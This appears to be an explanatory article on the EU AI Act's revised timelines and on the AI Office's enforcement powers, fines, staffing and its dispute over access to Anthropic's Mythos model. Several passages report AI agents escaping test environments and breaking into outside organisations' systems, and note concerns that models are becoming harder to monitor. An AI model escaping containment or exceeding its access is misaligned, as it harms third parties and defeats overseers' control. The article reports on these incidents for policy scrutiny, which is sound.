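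On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus. The high-risk rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other help were ready, or on a final date at the latest. On 7 May 2026 negotiators agreed on fixed dates instead, so companies know when the rules begin even if the standards are late again. The law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

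| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over model makers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Software-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
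| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the new dates. The companies that had asked for a pause got most of what they wanted for high-risk systems, but nothing for general-purpose models. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, noted after the May deal that the AI Office's enforcement date had not changed.

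Raposo argues that the EU has only given itself more time. The delay solves the immediate problem of missing standards but doesn't address her objection that the requirements themselves are too heavy.

### Working with other countries

Sioli told CSIS that the United States is an ally with which the EU "may have differences in certain views". She said the two had recently cooperated most closely in the international network of AI safety institutes, a group of government bodies that test advanced models. The members compare methods and run joint tests, for example to see how a model behaves in different languages.

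Sioli said that Britain and the United States had replaced "safety" with "security" in the names of their institutes, and that the network's members were looking for a new name. The American institute had actually become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which contains neither word.

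The new name describes the work fairly well. In 2025 the members published joint tests of models in ten languages and of AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. This work helps the AI Office, which needs reliable ways to evaluate models. But the network can't make rules, and a government that helps develop a test doesn't have to require companies to pass it.

She was more cautious about China, which had published a plan for the global governance of AI in July 2025. Sioli welcomed any proposal for dialogue but said that she did "not know yet" how China's initiatives would develop. She also objected to defining responsible AI only as safety from biological or nuclear misuse, arguing that a model's maker must also protect personal data and respect copyright. She said this might be uncomfortable "for certain parts of the world". It is uncomfortable for some American companies too,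 since xAI declined to sign the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice.

Sioli's main offer to poorer countries is to share technology. The EU funds algorithms for public purposes such as recognising cancer and preparing for disasters, and she suggested that countries in the Global South could retrain them on local data. She acknowledged that they would also need skills and capacity. She named no country that had received such an algorithm. Commissioner Virkkunen made a similar argument at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. In Telecom Live's *Rules are necessary for AI, but they must support innovation*, Virkkunen said that AI governance should move beyond debates about safety to access and practical benefits, especially for emerging economies.

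The EU has had less success getting binding global rules. Its main achievement is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the EU, Britain and the United States signed in September 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and applies mainly to governments. Each country can decide how to deal with private companies, so the convention doesn't oblige other countries to copy the AI Act's duties for model makers.

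## How does the AI Office enforce the rules, and does it have the means?

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from model providers and test their models. The Commission can then order changes, take a model off the EU market or fine the company. By 6 December the Office had sent several sets of questions, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies it had asked for further details.

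### From a request to a fine

Enforcement normally starts with a request for information. The Commission can ask for the documents the Act already requires, or for anything else it needs to judge whether a provider complies. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a page in its online guide to the Act, a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the fines for misleading answers. The Office can choose to talk to the provider before sending a request.

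If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for example when the Scientific Panel sends it a formal alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July, lets the testers request the source code, the model's weights (its parameters) and access to the servers that host it. The Commission can ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't track the testers. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a question about documentation would hardly justify handing over the weights.

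The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, and can choose members of the Scientific Panel without a further selection procedure. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months, but such contracts don't automatically exclude anyone. A stricter rule would be hard to apply, because few people outside the companies know how to test the largest models.

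After that, the Commission can request changes under *Article 93* of the AI Act. It can tell a provider to fulfil basic duties such as documentation. It can also make a provider reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Where necessary, it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. An open model would be hard to recall once people have downloaded it.

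A provider can avoid this by offering to take its own measures to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

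#### How large a fine can be

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, gives misleading information, ignores a requested measure or refuses access to its model. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for each of these at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but the Act does not set a lower maximum for model providers.

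| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company's turnover, the larger the share the maximum fine represents, reaching 7.5% for the smaller company in the table. Christoph estimates the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The actual fine depends on how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and the Commission must also take account of commitments made under the Code of Practice.

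Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. Three weeks is short for a dispute about how a company trained and tested a model, but the Commission can allow more time. The company can see the evidence against it, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see confidential documents as well. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

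### The dispute over Mythos

In spring 2026 the Office had none of these powers, and it wanted to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos but could not get access to it. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Anthropic had not released it to the general public.

On 6 May, Sioli confirmed to the European Parliament's internal market committee that talks with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos, as LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. She said that Anthropic would come under her Office's jurisdiction in August if it wanted to operate in the EU. She also hoped that if the company released Mythos to the public, it would, as a signatory of the Code, take all the precautions it had promised.

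She told MEPs that "our analysis of the model" had shown significant capabilities. Since her staff had no access to the model, they presumably based that analysis on published results and what Anthropic had told them. She also warned that other models would soon have similar abilities and make it harder for Europe to defend itself. Within a week, Politico reported that OpenAI was offering the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit weaknesses in cyber defences.

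Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, was more definite than Sioli about Mythos. He said that once the Office had its powers, the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed". Neither statement settles whether the Office could demand access to a model its maker had kept off the EU market.

Despina Spanou, a senior official in Sioli's department, told the same hearing that the discussion should not be only about Mythos. She wanted governments and companies to apply the EU's existing cybersecurity laws, which would help against attacks that use any AI model. Her advice was sensible, but it didn't help the Office find out what Mythos could do.

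The Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer, which concerned a model called GPT-5.5 Cyber. But The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators still depended on companies volunteering access. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to help while its competitor was under pressure.

Before August, Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe. ENISA supports Sioli's department on cybersecurity, so its access could help her staff indirectly. But ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, and an offer to help with Europe's defences is different from letting a regulator check a company's compliance. Later that summer, The Next Web reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to access some advanced models, including Mythos. The Commission promised a blueprint for organising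 such access.

A provider that refuses access now risks a fine. Virkkunen had told Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary", so the Office must decide when it needs access to a model and justify the demand.

### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that the requests, titled "Simple request for information", were less simple than that suggests. He concluded that the Office expected companies to have already checked whether the rules covered their models, prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties.

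In two October speeches, reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. This fits the expectation in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) that the Office would start with safety and security.

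In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into outside organisations' systems, which gave a recent reason to ask about secure environments. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies by 31 July. The companies handed over some documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

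By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. That question extends beyond the summer's incidents to whether a company would notice a future one.

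*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said, however, that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This suggests that the Commission had not yet made either company open a model for testing over the incidents. Euronews reported in October that the EU was "investigating" the companies, but that investigation consisted of requests for information.

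Four months without a fine is not unusually slow. According to Christoph, the Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest of them in 2023. It opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act did not apply to their tests. The Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its maker places it on the market or puts it into service, according to a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

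In October, legal experts questioned whether the Commission's powers covered the two incidents, because both happened during testing. Recital 25, which explains the Act's research exemption, helps their case. It applies the exemption to research and testing for a future product as well as to pure science, because lawmakers did not want to hold back research.

Bloomberg's sources gave the opposing view, that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this view, a company has to consider what a model might do in a test, and an escape may show that the company didn't do so properly.

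Some duties start before a model is released. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, gives the example of the duty to notify the Commission, which can apply while a company is still developing a model. The Commission's guidelines also treat the main training run as the start of a model's lifecycle. But an early duty to notify doesn't prove that every other duty applies at the same time, and the guidelines can't override the Act.

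The exemption also has limits that could matter here:

- **Testing in real-world conditions** is not exempt. An agent that enters another organisation's computers has plainly reached the real world, but its developer had meant to run a closed test, so a court might not count this as real-world testing.
- **Putting a model into service** ends the exemption. If a company's own staff already use a model for their ordinary work, it is arguably in service even though no customer has it.
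- **Placing a model on the market** ends it too. The guidelines count later versions from the same training run as the same model, so a test of an upgrade to an existing product may not be exempt.

The companies' reading of the law is more natural if their models had never been used outside research, but the Commission's position is better if the models were already on sale or in everyday use. If the companies are right, the Office could have little control when developers are first discovering what a new model can do.

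### Staff and expertise

The Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The two units that do most of the supervision had about half the staff, with 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for active enforcement, counted only about 35 people working on enforcement, possibly because she left out the safety unit.

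The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If these two units got all 38, they would have 110 people. Pour Demain, a non-profit, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Office's workload has also grown. It now enforces the rules on AI systems, such as chatbots, when the same company makes both the system and the underlying model, and it is responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities would otherwise have supervised many of these products.

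Testing an advanced model takes technical skill as well as enough staff. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The European Commission announced only as enforcement began, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), that Alessandro Abate would fill the long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser, so he had little time to prepare for the first requests.

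The Scientific Panel provides outside expertise. The European Commission appointed the panel's members in June for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of them work in academia. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, who also helped write the Code. Abate is on the published list too, although he now advises the Office directly.

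The panel can warn the Office about systemic risks, ask the Commission to request information from a company and advise on how to test models. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Members also discussed AI that improves itself and whether people can still monitor advanced models. The November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic also covered monitoring, though the Commission has not said that the panel suggested them.

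The Office also relies on people who see problems before it does. It has opened three confidential channels:

- **The complaint tool** lets any person or organisation report a provider of an AI system that the Office supervises.
- **The whistleblower tool** is for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models.
- **A channel for downstream providers** lets companies that build on someone else's model report its maker. If such a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before it drops the case.

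The whistleblower tool could be particularly useful for incidents inside a company, which outsiders may never notice.

### Critics and the Commission's replies

In April, Politico reported that the AI Office's own officials thought it had too few staff and too little authority within the Commission to respond to a major crisis. The proposed posts would help with staffing, but the lack of authority would remain because Sioli is still a director inside a larger department and needs her superiors for any formal decision.

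MEPs have complained that the Office learns about problems too late. Brando Benifei said of the OpenAI incident that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Commission can reply that it was talking to both companies within days of their announcements and could not compel answers until August. But providers of models with systemic risk already had to report serious incidents. Benifei's complaint is partly about the companies if that requirement covered these tests, and about a gap in the law if it didn't.

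Touzet wants the Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. She argues that it should look at biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a visible accident, and expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". The Office seems to have followed part of this advice, since Virkkunen said its first requests went to providers of the most advanced models.

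In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations published an open letter to EU leaders, which the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined. They asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked that the EU be able to check claims about computing power and test results. This objection is stronger than one about staff shortages alone, because a larger Office that only read companies' documents would still depend on what companies declared. The Commission already has the legal power to check such claims, but it needs people who can carry out the tests.

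The Commission official who spoke to Soares said the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers while it monitored the market. Dialogue may get the Office information faster than a legal dispute would, as long as companies believe the Commission is willing to go further.

American pressure could make the Commission more hesitant to enforce the rules. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The Commission was willing to fine Google anyway, but most of the companies making the largest AI models are American too.
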